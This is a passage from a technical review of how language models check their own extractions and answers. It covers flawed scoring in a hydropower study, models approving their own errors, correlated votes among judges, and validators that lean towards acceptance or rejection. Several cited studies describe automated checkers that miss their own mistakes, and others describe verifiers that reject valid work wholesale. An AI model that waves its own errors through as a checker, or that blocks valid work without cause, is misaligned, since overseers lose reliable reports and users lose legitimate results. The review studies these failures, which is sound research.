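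Only two of the 21 runs nearly agree with their rejection rates. In one, Llama 70B's lenient validator removed almost nothing. In the other, GPT-OSS 20B's moderate validator rejected about half of its values and raised precision from 0.697 to 0.853, the highest in the study. The filter formulas give this validator a t of 64% and an f of about 25%. It could partly distinguish correct values from wrong ones, but it discarded so many correct ones that F1 fell from 0.630 to 0.515.

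An unusual definition of the rejection rate, such as one that includes fields that were already null, might explain the mismatches in the larger models. But a filter cannot add values under any definition, so Yoon and colleagues must have scored the validated output of the four smaller models on a different basis from the unvalidated output. They do not explain what that basis was.

The study's breakdown by type of field covers the single-step output. Stream temperature is the only field in its category, so each model could return at most 209 values for it. Llama 3B had a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.005 on this field. With at most 209 values returned, that precision means only one was correct, and perfect recall means the answer key contained only that one. But Llama 70B's recall on the same field was 0.364, which requires at least eleven true values (4/11), so the two models' recall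 scores cannot both be correct for the same key.

The most likely explanation is that the scoring counted a true value as missed only when the model left the field blank. A wrong temperature would then lower precision but not recall, even if the chunk gave the right one. The standard formulas from the Message Understanding Conference count such an error against both. Under the looser rule, a recall of 1.000 would mean only that the model filled in every field for which the chunk gave a value and got at least one right.

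The category breakdown is also inconsistent with the overall scores. Qwen 0.6B's overall precision before validation was 0.211, but its precision was no higher than 0.114 in any of the six categories. Averaging the categories, weighted by their number of fields, gives about 0.05 for Qwen 0.6B and 0.05 to 0.06 for Llama 1B and Llama 3B. These averages are much closer to the validated scores than to the unvalidated ones. If the validated rows and the breakdown share a scoring method, the small models' apparent sharp drop in precision may come mostly from a change in scoring method rather than from validation. The published figures are not enough to determine whether it does.

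### The claimed threshold at 14 billion parameters

The study's main practical claim is that self-validation starts to work at about 14 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues contrast F1 scores below 0.15 for the smaller models after validation with 0.64 for Qwen 14B. They connect the jump to emergent abilities, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as previously unobserved abilities that researchers have linked to scaling up models. They also quote another survey as finding no reasoning ability in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but their citation has x's in place of part of its identifying number.

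The F1 scores before and after validation do not show a threshold.

| Model | No validation | Lenient | Moderate | Stringent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.348 | 0.066 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Llama 1B | 0.318 | 0.090 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3B | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.633 | 0.640 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.630 | 0.631 | 0.515 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
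| Llama 70B | 0.702 | 0.701 | 0.736 | 0.767 |

Validation did not consistently help the models above 14 billion parameters, as it should have if it became useful at that size. It did not help Qwen 32B, whose best score came without it, and it barely helped GPT-OSS 20B. It apparently did help Llama 70B, which rose from 0.702 to 0.767, although Yoon and colleagues write in their discussion that only the 14B model benefited.

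Neither gain passes the consistency test. Qwen 14B's precision fell from 0.629 to 0.471 after stringent validation, so its higher F1 comes entirely from the impossible rise in recall. If recall had stayed at 0.490, F1 would have dropped to about 0.48. Llama 70B's stringent validator rejected 7.5% of values. Even if all of them were wrong, precision could have risen only to about 0.63, not the reported 0.691, and F1 only to about 0.735.

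The choice of models would make a threshold hard to locate even with sound scores. There was no model between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and only one at 14 billion. The seven models came from three families with different training, so size was not the only difference between them. Each combination of model and prompt ran once, on eight licences.

Before validation, the 14B model was not far ahead of the best small one. The categorical prompt, which sorts the fields into groups, raised Llama 3B to an F1 of 0.508. Qwen 14B scored 0.495 with that prompt and 0.551 with its best, and the rule-based program scored 0.549. The categorical prompt also doubled Llama 3B's precision to 0.432 but lowered its recall from 0.950 to 0.616. The same small model was thus much more selective about filling blanks under one prompt than another, which counts against treating over-filling as a fixed property of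 model size.

### Asking first whether the value is present

The two-step prompt was meant to prevent false values by making the model consider whether there was anything to extract. It produced the worst results in the study, although it seems a sensible precaution for a task in which most answers are null. F1 fell to 0.041 for GPT-OSS 20B, 0.048 for Qwen 32B and 0.051 for Llama 70B, and Llama 3B returned no correct values.

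The three largest models failed in two different ways. Qwen 32B had a recall of 0.994 and a precision of 0.025, so it showed the perfect-recall pattern despite being well above the supposed threshold. It returned about 40 values for every true one, compared with 1.2 under the single-step prompt. GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 70B missed most of the true values, with recalls of 0.149 and 0.224, and about 97% of the values they returned were wrong.

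Yoon and colleagues suggest that a prompt with several turns may fail when a model does not retain the context. That explanation is odd because the two smallest models scored 0.262 and 0.277, far better than the largest. Even a model that answered "maybe" to every question would go on to extract all 17 fields, as in the single-step prompt, and should score about as well as it did there. A fault in the scoring, or in the program that passed the first answers to the second step, seems at least as likely as a failure of reasoning, so the collapse is a poor reason to avoid asking first whether each field is present.

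The team's 2026 experiment shows that a detection step can work on similar documents. The task was to find paragraphs that impose environmental obligations, such as building a fish passage, and sort them into categories. BERT, a small language model trained on earlier licences that experts had labelled, first flagged the paragraphs that seemed to contain an obligation. It found 693 of 753 relevant paragraphs, a recall of 0.920, and wrongly flagged 406 of the 5,107 irrelevant ones. Its precision was 0.631, compared with 0.128 if it had flagged every paragraph. A 20-billion-parameter language model then assigned the categories. The combination had an F1 of 0.524, against 0.416 when the large model did both steps. Unlike the two-step prompt, this detector had learned to recognise irrelevant text from thousands of paragraphs.

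### Perfect recall as a warning sign

The hydropower study's most dependable result is that the small models' output was poor before any validation. With the single-step prompt, the three smallest models had recalls between 0.950 and 0.987 and precisions between 0.189 and 0.211, so about four in five of their values were wrong. The breakdown by field type gives even lower precision. The exact figures depend on GPT-4o mini's answer key and on an uncertain definition of recall, but by both the overall scores and the breakdown, these models filled in far more fields than the licences supported.

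*EPPCMinerBen* (Fodeh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a test with human labels. The models had to extract the words that supported a given label, such as a request for approval, from messages between patients and clinicians. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3B had a recall of 71% and a precision of 9%, and Llama 8B had 86% and 27%. Qwen 14B was balanced, at 76% and 77%. Fodeh and colleagues attribute the small models' scores to copying large parts of the message, which captures the right words along with many wrong ones.

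One of the largest models had a milder version of the same problem, which weakens the case for a threshold near 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.3-70B had the highest recall in the test, 90%, but a precision of 59%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised its precision to 74% and lowered its recall to 84%. Llama-3.1-70B, a model of the same size, had a precision of 74% without any examples. Training and prompting evidently matter as well as size.

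Perfect recall does not prove that a system accepts everything, either. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose which papers belonged in 23 medical reviews. With a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, GPT-3.5 kept every eligible paper in a test set of 800, with a precision of 0.458. Keeping everything would have given a precision of 0.339, the share of papers that were eligible. The model had rejected 39% of the ineligible papers, which is useful when a person will read the ones it keeps.

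Only about 0.2% of the nearly 120,000 papers in the full search results were eligible, so the same rejection rate would give a precision of about 0.004 on that set. That is also the lowest precision that Sanghera and colleagues report for it. A validator with a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.004 might therefore be discarding a large share of the wrong values or none of them, depending on the precision of the data it received.

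## Why a model misses its own mistakes

The validators examined so far accepted many wrong values, although they were prompted to compare each value with the source. One explanation is that the validator repeats the extractor's mistakes. In self-validation, the same model reads the document twice, so whatever leads to a wrong value in the first call can also lead the second call to approve it.

### From one misreading to two errors

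In the dam example, the false mean annual flow of 1,200 could get through the pipeline in four steps:

1. The extractor looks for a flow in cubic feet per second, finds 1,200, and takes the turbine capacity for the river's flow.
2. The validator has the same parameters and the same licence, so the two quantities are as easy to confuse as before.
3. The validation prompt contains the number 1,200, which directs the model to the one passage where that number occurs. The passage has the right unit and also concerns water at the dam.
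4. The model treats the passage as support and accepts the value.

The validator misses more errors when it tends to make the same mistakes as the extractor. Suppose each confuses these quantities in 20% of licences. If their mistakes were independent, the validator would approve about 20 of every 100 of the extractor's errors. If they made mistakes on the same licences, the validator would approve all 100, even though its overall accuracy would be the same.

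The second step is how self-validation works. Researchers have measured parts of the other steps, mostly outside document extraction. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeat and approve their own errors about medical images. That paper and others also tested whether showing the model a proposed answer affects its verdict. The rest is conjecture, because these experiments compare answers and do not trace how a misreading inside the model leads from the wrong value to its approval.

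### Models judging their own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues gave six small open-weight models questions from five collections of medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it contains a particular finding. Each model answered a question and then, in a new conversation, received the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate language model marked the models' answers against the reference answers, and a human expert agreed with its marking in 98 of 100 cases.

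On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The reported averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their correct answers. This makes t/f in the filter formulas about 1.15, so the check would barely change the ratio of correct to wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. That figure is adjusted for other differences, and the plain averages imply a ratio of about 11. Neither number is evidence of shared mistakes, and the 56-fold figure mostly reflects a general tendency to accept answers. A validator that accepted 88% of all answers at random would misjudge about 88% of the wrong answers and 12% of the correct ones, giving an odds ratio of about 54 even with no blind spot for any particular error.

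A second experiment tested for shared mistakes more directly. All six models judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had produced them, giving 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. The analysis allowed for some validators being more lenient than others and for some models' errors being more convincing to all validators. For every model, the odds of accepting an error were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A validator that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and about 93% at the high end.

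This could be a general preference for familiar answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues ran a third experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For correct answers, the difference was about 10 points. So more than half of the preference also appeared when the answers were correct, and about 7 points were specific to errors. Those 7 points came from three of the six models, while the other three had a difference near zero or in the opposite direction. Models do seem to have more trouble rejecting their own errors, but the effect beyond a general preference is modest and varies between models.

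The models also tended to repeat an error when they could not see their first answer. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the same model the same question again. Only 8% of the new answers were correct. About 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it (the paper's headline figure is 79%), and the remaining 16% were wrong in another way or unclear. If extraction works similarly, asking the model again for the dam's mean annual flow would usually return 1,200 again, and the match would make the value look well supported.

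Hiding the proposed answer therefore doesn't remove the shared error, but showing it causes other problems. Jin and colleagues took 255 answers that the model Phi-4 had accepted and substituted a rival answer to the same question. Phi-4 accepted both answers in 187 cases. In 68 of the 255 cases the two answers were "yes" and "no", and Phi-4 accepted both 63 times. In those cases the verdict depended more on the answer in the prompt than on the image.

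Other evidence suggests that removing this influence helps only a little. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares having a model check its reasoning with the whole response in view and having it answer separate questions about the response. In its tests, the separate questions raised the check's recall from 55% to 59% and left its specificity unchanged. Polak and Morgan's extraction test had a similar result. Asking each question in a new conversation mainly made the model reject more correct data.

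Jin and colleagues had more success when they changed the question. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model for every step and rechecks only accepted answers. The model first answers the original question again from scratch. If the new answer differs, the model turns the difference into a neutral question about the image. In a new call, it answers that question without seeing either earlier answer. In a final call, it decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which came first. For the dam, a comparable question would be what the figure of 1,200 describes, with no mention of mean annual flow.

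MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from just over 70% to between 40% and 45%, depending on which of the paper's tables are averaged. The model became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but its acceptance of correct answers also fell, from just over 80% to just over 60%. Used as a filter, it would discard more than a third of the correct data. MirageCheck also needed about nine model calls per answer.

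### Using a different model as the validator

If shared errors are the problem, a different model should make a better validator. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open-weight models from seven families, including Llama and Qwen, on nine benchmarks. A "solver" model answered each question, and a validator judged whether the answer was correct. In the main comparison, each of 21 models judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

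Lu and colleagues scored each pair by *verifier gain*, the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the solver. In the notation of the filter formulas, this is the precision after filtering minus p, which simplifies to:

- verifier gain = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The validator with t = 0.98 and f = 0.70 from the earlier example has a verifier gain of 4.8 percentage points when p is 0.80. Verifier gain suits a system that resamples the solver until the validator accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues ran such a system with 144 solver–validator pairs and up to ten attempts per question, and verifier gain predicted the real improvement well. An extraction filter usually leaves a rejected field blank, so verifier gain reflects the filter's precision but not the correct values it loses.

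Self-validation produced the smallest gains, and validation by a model from another family produced the largest. More accurate models did not gain more from checking themselves. They tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

To test whether resemblance was the cause, Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' written solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. When the solver and verifier came from different model families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose. Gains within a family were too small to show a clear trend.

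Reasoning training, which is later training that rewards a model for working through problems to the right answer, had a similar effect. It raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points for the Qwen3 models and by 8 for the older Qwen2.5 models. It also made both groups accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-validation, though they gained more from judging other families' answers.

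Another explanation for the weak self-validation of reasoning models is that they already check their work while solving problems. Lu and colleagues, who propose this, searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". They found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already fixed the errors it can recognise, it will find few more in a second check. These phrases do not prove that a useful check took place, but the difference between the model families is very large.

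The two explanations are compatible, because the errors that survive a model's first check are the ones its checks tend to miss. But earlier checking cannot easily explain the similarity result, because the analysis behind it did not include self-validation.

The way verifier gain is measured may also account for some of the pattern. The gain cannot exceed 1 − p, the solver's error rate. When a better model checks itself, it has fewer errors to remove because it is also a better solver, whereas models from other families make as many errors as before. Its gain from checking them can therefore grow even if it is no better at judging their answers than its own. The rise in false acceptance is stronger evidence because that rate is calculated only from wrong answers.

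A strong model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be unusually convincing. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors made by automatic checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) cite an experiment in which a validator accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a strong model's.

None of the nine benchmarks involves extracting values from a document. They cover Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. The solver has to calculate the answer or recall it from training, whereas an extractor is given the source text. A validator from another family is a reasonable choice for extraction, but these results do not show how much it would help. In the pipeline of Kang and colleagues, an OpenAI model checked the output of a DeepSeek model and still accepted 57% of the wrong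 relations.

### When checking is easier than producing

Self-validation assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which is clearly true for Sudoku. Filling the grid may take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. A model can apply those rules even if its method of solving was faulty.

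In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the *generation-verification gap*, the accuracy a model gains by keeping only the answers it rates highly. They had each model produce 128 answers to each question and rate them all. On mathematics problems, medium and large models usually gained something when they reasoned before rating, while the smallest models gained almost nothing. Most models did not improve on tasks that involved retrieving information.

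Lu and colleagues likewise found that validation helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less on questions about science or general knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A model that does not know when a dam was completed has no independent way to judge a proposed date from memory.

Checking an answer can, however, be easier than recalling it, at least for facts that a model has only partly learned. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated material damaged their ability to produce the answers much more than their ability to recognise them.

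That advantage may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. In the main tests, Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, and they point out that some are much easier to reject than others, as "Banana" is compared with "London" for the capital of France. In self-validation, the model has just produced every wrong answer itself, so most will look plausible to it.

Davidson and colleagues also found that when they retrained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. A model that has learned outdated facts about a dam might likewise approve an old figure when checking an extraction, although having the current licence in the prompt should reduce that risk.

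The benefit of checking an extraction should depend on the kind of error. One example is the conversion error that turned a minimum flow of 4.2 cubic metres per second into 42. To catch it, the validator only has to find the original figure and repeat one multiplication. As with a mathematics problem, this error is easier to catch than to avoid, provided that the validator does the calculation and doesn't just judge whether 42 looks reasonable.

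The validator has no passage to check a fabricated value such as 830 against, but a simple search program can catch it because the number isn't in the source. The misplaced 1,200 is harder to catch, even though the validator can easily find it in the text. The validator must distinguish the capacity of the turbines from the flow of the river, which the extractor has already failed to do, so checking the value is nearly the same task as extracting it.

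Correct values can also be hard to confirm. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracts details such as eligibility criteria from published reviews and checks them against exact passages. The model often extracted the right information, but the validation step blanked the field, mostly when the evidence was spread over several sentences or needed some interpretation. The strict check looked for a single passage, so it could miss evidence that the model had combined from several sentences.

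The same model can still be a useful validator if the second call has something the first one lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists four such advantages for checking long tasks: competing answers from several attempts, a narrower question, new evidence from a lookup or calculation, and a list of checks based on past failures. In the dam example, if a second extraction returned null, the validator would have a disagreement to investigate. The list of checks might include "do not confuse turbine capacity with river flow". These additions change what the model is asked or shown, so its second answer is less likely to repeat the first.

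### Errors in producing and errors in judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, proves a theorem that links a model's errors in producing statements to its errors in judging them. The theorem concerns a *base model*, which has learned the patterns of a large body of text but has had no later training to follow instructions. The paper divides all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and assumes that the training text contains only valid statements.

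They then turn the model into a judge. The judge calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Half of its test cases are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. If err is the probability that the model produces an error, and err_j is the judge's error rate, then:

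- err ≥ 2 × err_j − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small for base models because ordinary training reduces it.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake. Each half of the test counts equally, so 2 × err_j is the share of errors that the judge accepts plus the share of valid statements that it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted share of errors is at most the probability that the model gives to those errors. The rejected share of valid statements is at most δ more than the probability that the model gives to everything the judge rejects. That probability is divided between rejected errors and rejected valid statements.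 There are at most |V| rejected valid statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The accepted and rejected errors together have probability err, so 2 × err_j ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the inequality.

A version with prompts covers questions such as a person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time and δ is close to zero, the model must produce a wrong date at least 39% of the time.

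The inequality sets a minimum for a model's production errors, given its judging errors. It does not imply that a model that hallucinates a value must also fail to recognise the mistake. A model could produce many errors and still judge every statement correctly, because that minimum would then be zero or less. If anything, the result supports the premise of self-validation, since it implies that producing valid statements is at least as hard, in this sense, as recognising them.

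The judge in the theorem applies a threshold to the model's probabilities, whereas a validator in a pipeline answers a written question, so their verdicts may differ. The theorem's test errors are random, while a validator has to judge the extractor's own mistakes, which are usually more convincing than random ones. Commercial models also go through further training that can change their calibration. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise reply "I don't know".

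### Why more votes add little

Another common remedy is to run several validators and take a majority vote. This works well if their mistakes are independent. With five validators that are each right 80% of the time, the majority would then be right about 94% of the time. But if all five confuse turbine capacity with river flow, they will all give the same wrong verdict on the dam's mean annual flow.

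A formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent votes that would be worth as much as n correlated ones:

- effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between the validators' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, but correlation multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)r. As n grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

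Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated the correlation for juries formed by sampling one model several times with some randomness. Each jury picked the better of two responses to an instruction. The correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax's models. The table applies the formula to these figures and to a mixed panel of nine models studied by Kohli (2026) in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

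| Source of the votes | Correlation (r) | Effective votes from five | Maximum with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3 model, repeated | 0.944–0.972 | 1.02–1.05 | 1.03–1.06 |
| One MiniMax model, repeated | 0.664–0.706 | 1.31–1.37 | 1.42–1.51 |
| Different models from seven families | 0.391 | 1.95 | 2.56 |

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example understates what voting can do, because the model was right less than half the time, and a majority vote among independent voters that inaccurate would lower accuracy. In a broader and more convincing test, Yang and colleagues predicted the accuracy of all the single-model juries, first assuming independent votes and then allowing for correlation. On the same task, allowing for correlation reduced the typical prediction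 error from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8.

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi repeat Kohli's claim that nine frontier judges carry about two effective votes. Kohli asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct. The models had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

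Agreement among the nine models was also weaker evidence than it appeared. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

Mixing model families helped less in Kohli's panel than the work of Lu and colleagues might suggest. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different companies and about 0.436 between models from the same one. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation among models from the same developer, but also among models that are individually accurate. Choosing the best model from each company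 could therefore reintroduce some of the shared errors that mixing was meant to remove.

Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key rather than in the models. If a label is wrong or depends on an unstated convention, every sensible judge will seem to make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between two different kinds of automatic judge, but could not determine whether they came from common training, unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters. Ambiguous labels probably don't fully explain the correlation in Kohli's test, because the nine models had only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

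These tests all used classification or preference tasks, so the correlations for extraction could be higher or lower. The medical image study most directly compares repeating a check with changing it. Jin and colleagues found that, on cases where both methods gave a verdict, a majority vote of nine ordinary self-checks accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56% with about the same number of calls. The comparison somewhat favours MirageCheck, because the nine self-checks ran at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time.

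## Leaning towards acceptance, and what stricter prompts change

A validator may accept a wrong value because it cannot distinguish it from a correct one, or because it accepts values on weak evidence. A stricter prompt can raise the evidence required for acceptance, but that helps little if the validator cannot distinguish wrong values from correct ones. *Signal detection theory* provides separate measures of these two faults.

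### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Suppose a validator forms an internal score for how well the licence supports each value, and accepts every value that scores above a fixed threshold. The scores of correct values form one bell curve, and the scores of wrong values form another with a lower average. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. Better discrimination means the curves are further apart, so f can fall without lowering t.

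The distance between the curves is called d' ("d-prime"), and it can be calculated from the two acceptance rates alone:

- d' = z(t) − z(f)

The function z turns a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For the earlier example of a validator with t = 0.98 and f = 0.70, d' is 2.05 − 0.52, or 1.53. If a validator decides by coin toss, t equals f, so d' is 0. The formula assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide, which is only roughly true.

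The same two rates also show which way a validator leans:

- c = −(z(t) + z(f)) / 2

At c = 0, the validator rejects correct values as often as it accepts wrong ones. A negative c means it leans towards acceptance, and the example validator has a c of −1.29.

These measures distinguish validators that all seemed weak in the same way. The one that checked lifestyle and disease relations accepted 98% of correct relations and 57% of wrong ones, a d' of about 1.9. It could tell them apart fairly well but was too lenient, so a higher threshold might have helped. The models that checked their own answers about medical images accepted 81% of correct answers and 71% of wrong ones, a d' of only 0.3. They were also lenient, but a higher threshold would have discarded correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. GPT-4's follow-up questions in ChatExtract had a d' of about 2.7 and almost no lean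 towards accepting or rejecting.

Validators can also lean further towards acceptance as they become less reliable. Across 30 combinations of model and medical image collection, Jin and colleagues found that their measure of bias towards acceptance rose by about 12 points for every 10-point rise in the validator's error rate.

### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured a strong lean towards acceptance in 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged comments that language models had written about 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled almost 6,000 of these comments as valid or invalid. An invalid comment gave incorrect advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

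Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. This weakness is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. In every 1,000 comments, a judge with t = 0.96 and f = 0.75 would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. Its accuracy would be 90.7%, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting every comment.

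Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other model, but it also accepted the fewest valid ones, 83.8%. Its d' is almost the same as that of the typical judge:

- typical judge: z(0.96) − z(0.75) = 1.751 − 0.674 = 1.08
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: z(0.838) − z(0.465) = 0.986 − (−0.088) = 1.07

Gemini had a higher threshold for accepting comments than the typical judge, but it separated valid from invalid comments no better. The difference in how well they separated them is too small to be meaningful, because the typical judge's rates are rounded. Gemini still leaned towards acceptance, with a c of −0.45 compared with −1.21 for the typical judge.

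Jain and colleagues did not test why the judges leaned towards acceptance. Their prompt included a warning that the comments might be invalid. But it also attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, and the first comment in its worked example was valid. Either of these details could have encouraged the judges to accept.

Majority voting did not help. It rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most judges accepted the typical invalid comment. Jain and colleagues had more success with a veto, which rejected a comment if at least four of the 14 judges called it invalid. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones, for a d' of about 1.2.

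That is a small improvement for 14 model calls. If each judge had independently rejected 25% of the invalid comments, a four-vote veto would have caught about 48% of them, so shared errors probably removed much of the benefit. More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no veto rule could have caught them. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold.

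A veto has to count only explicit rejections. The judges failed to return a usable verdict on 9.7% of the comments, often because they garbled the required format. A rule that required ten acceptances performed worse than the veto because it treated missing verdicts as rejections.

### Validators that reject too much

Models do not lean towards acceptance on every task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task, such as cancelling a booking or repairing software. They then ran the programs on nearly 5,000 solutions to 222 tasks. Every model's programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79% to 96% rejected, depending on the model) than at accepting valid ones (21% to 70% accepted).

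In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, between 88% and 96% of these false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. For one banking task, GPT-6-astra's program rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup that they used. The model had tested the program, but its test solution did not use the lookup either, and the test never ran successfully to the end.

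A program that checks extractions would make a similar mistake if it rejected a correct flow because the licence spells out "cubic feet per second" instead of writing "cfs". On average, the programs accepted 79% of valid solutions on tasks where they had to check the names and arguments of function calls, 40% for software repairs, and 28% for tasks that changed the state of a system, such as a booking record. Valid solutions to the last two kinds of task can differ in more ways, so a check based on one expected solution is more likely to reject the others.

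Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, found that models leaned towards rejection when they did the checking themselves. The models received a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement and had to decide whether the numbers were consistent. The test contained 43 consistent sets of statements and 62 in which Panda had changed one number. In seven of the 14 complete runs, the model flagged every consistent set as wrong, and in two more it flagged 41 of the 43.

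The arithmetic behind these false alarms was usually right. In Cisco's accounts, GPT-4.1 added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The simplified statement had left out other current assets, so the two figures should not have matched. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 were real but harmless differences like this one. The prompt probably contributed, because it listed sums for the models to check without warning that some items might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not test it across the models.

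With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 errors and flagged none of the consistent sets. Some of the changed numbers were easy to spot because they had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, the model caught 79% and still raised no false alarms.

Models also rejected too much when they had no source to consult. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether 12 models could identify, from memory, invented or altered references to scientific papers. They wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the genuine references. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of genuine references in the main test, nearly all of them to papers from 2021 to 2023. It flagged 76% in a second set, with papers from 2024 and 2025. The newer papers were less likely to be in its training data, and the model apparently treated unfamiliar references as false.

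The table puts some of these validators on the same scale. For the financial statements and references, "correct" means unaltered or genuine.

| Validator and task | Correct items accepted (t) | Wrong items accepted (f) | d' | Lean (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 83.8% | 46.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, references | 95.0% | 52.4% | 1.58 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, references | 29.8% | 8.9% | 0.82 | +0.94 |
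| Gemma 3 27B, financial statements | 79.1% | 50.0% | 0.81 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 3 235B, financial statements | 25.6% | 6.5% | 0.86 | +1.08 |

Gemma and Qwen separated consistent from altered statements about equally well, but Gemma accepted half of the altered statements, while Qwen rejected three-quarters of the consistent ones. A team would choose Qwen if it looked only at errors caught and Gemma if it looked only at false alarms.

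### What decides the lean

How far a judge leans towards acceptance depends on both the model and the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 judges of programming feedback but the most lenient of the 12 models that judged references. The models that checked financial statements had essentially the same prompt, yet their false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

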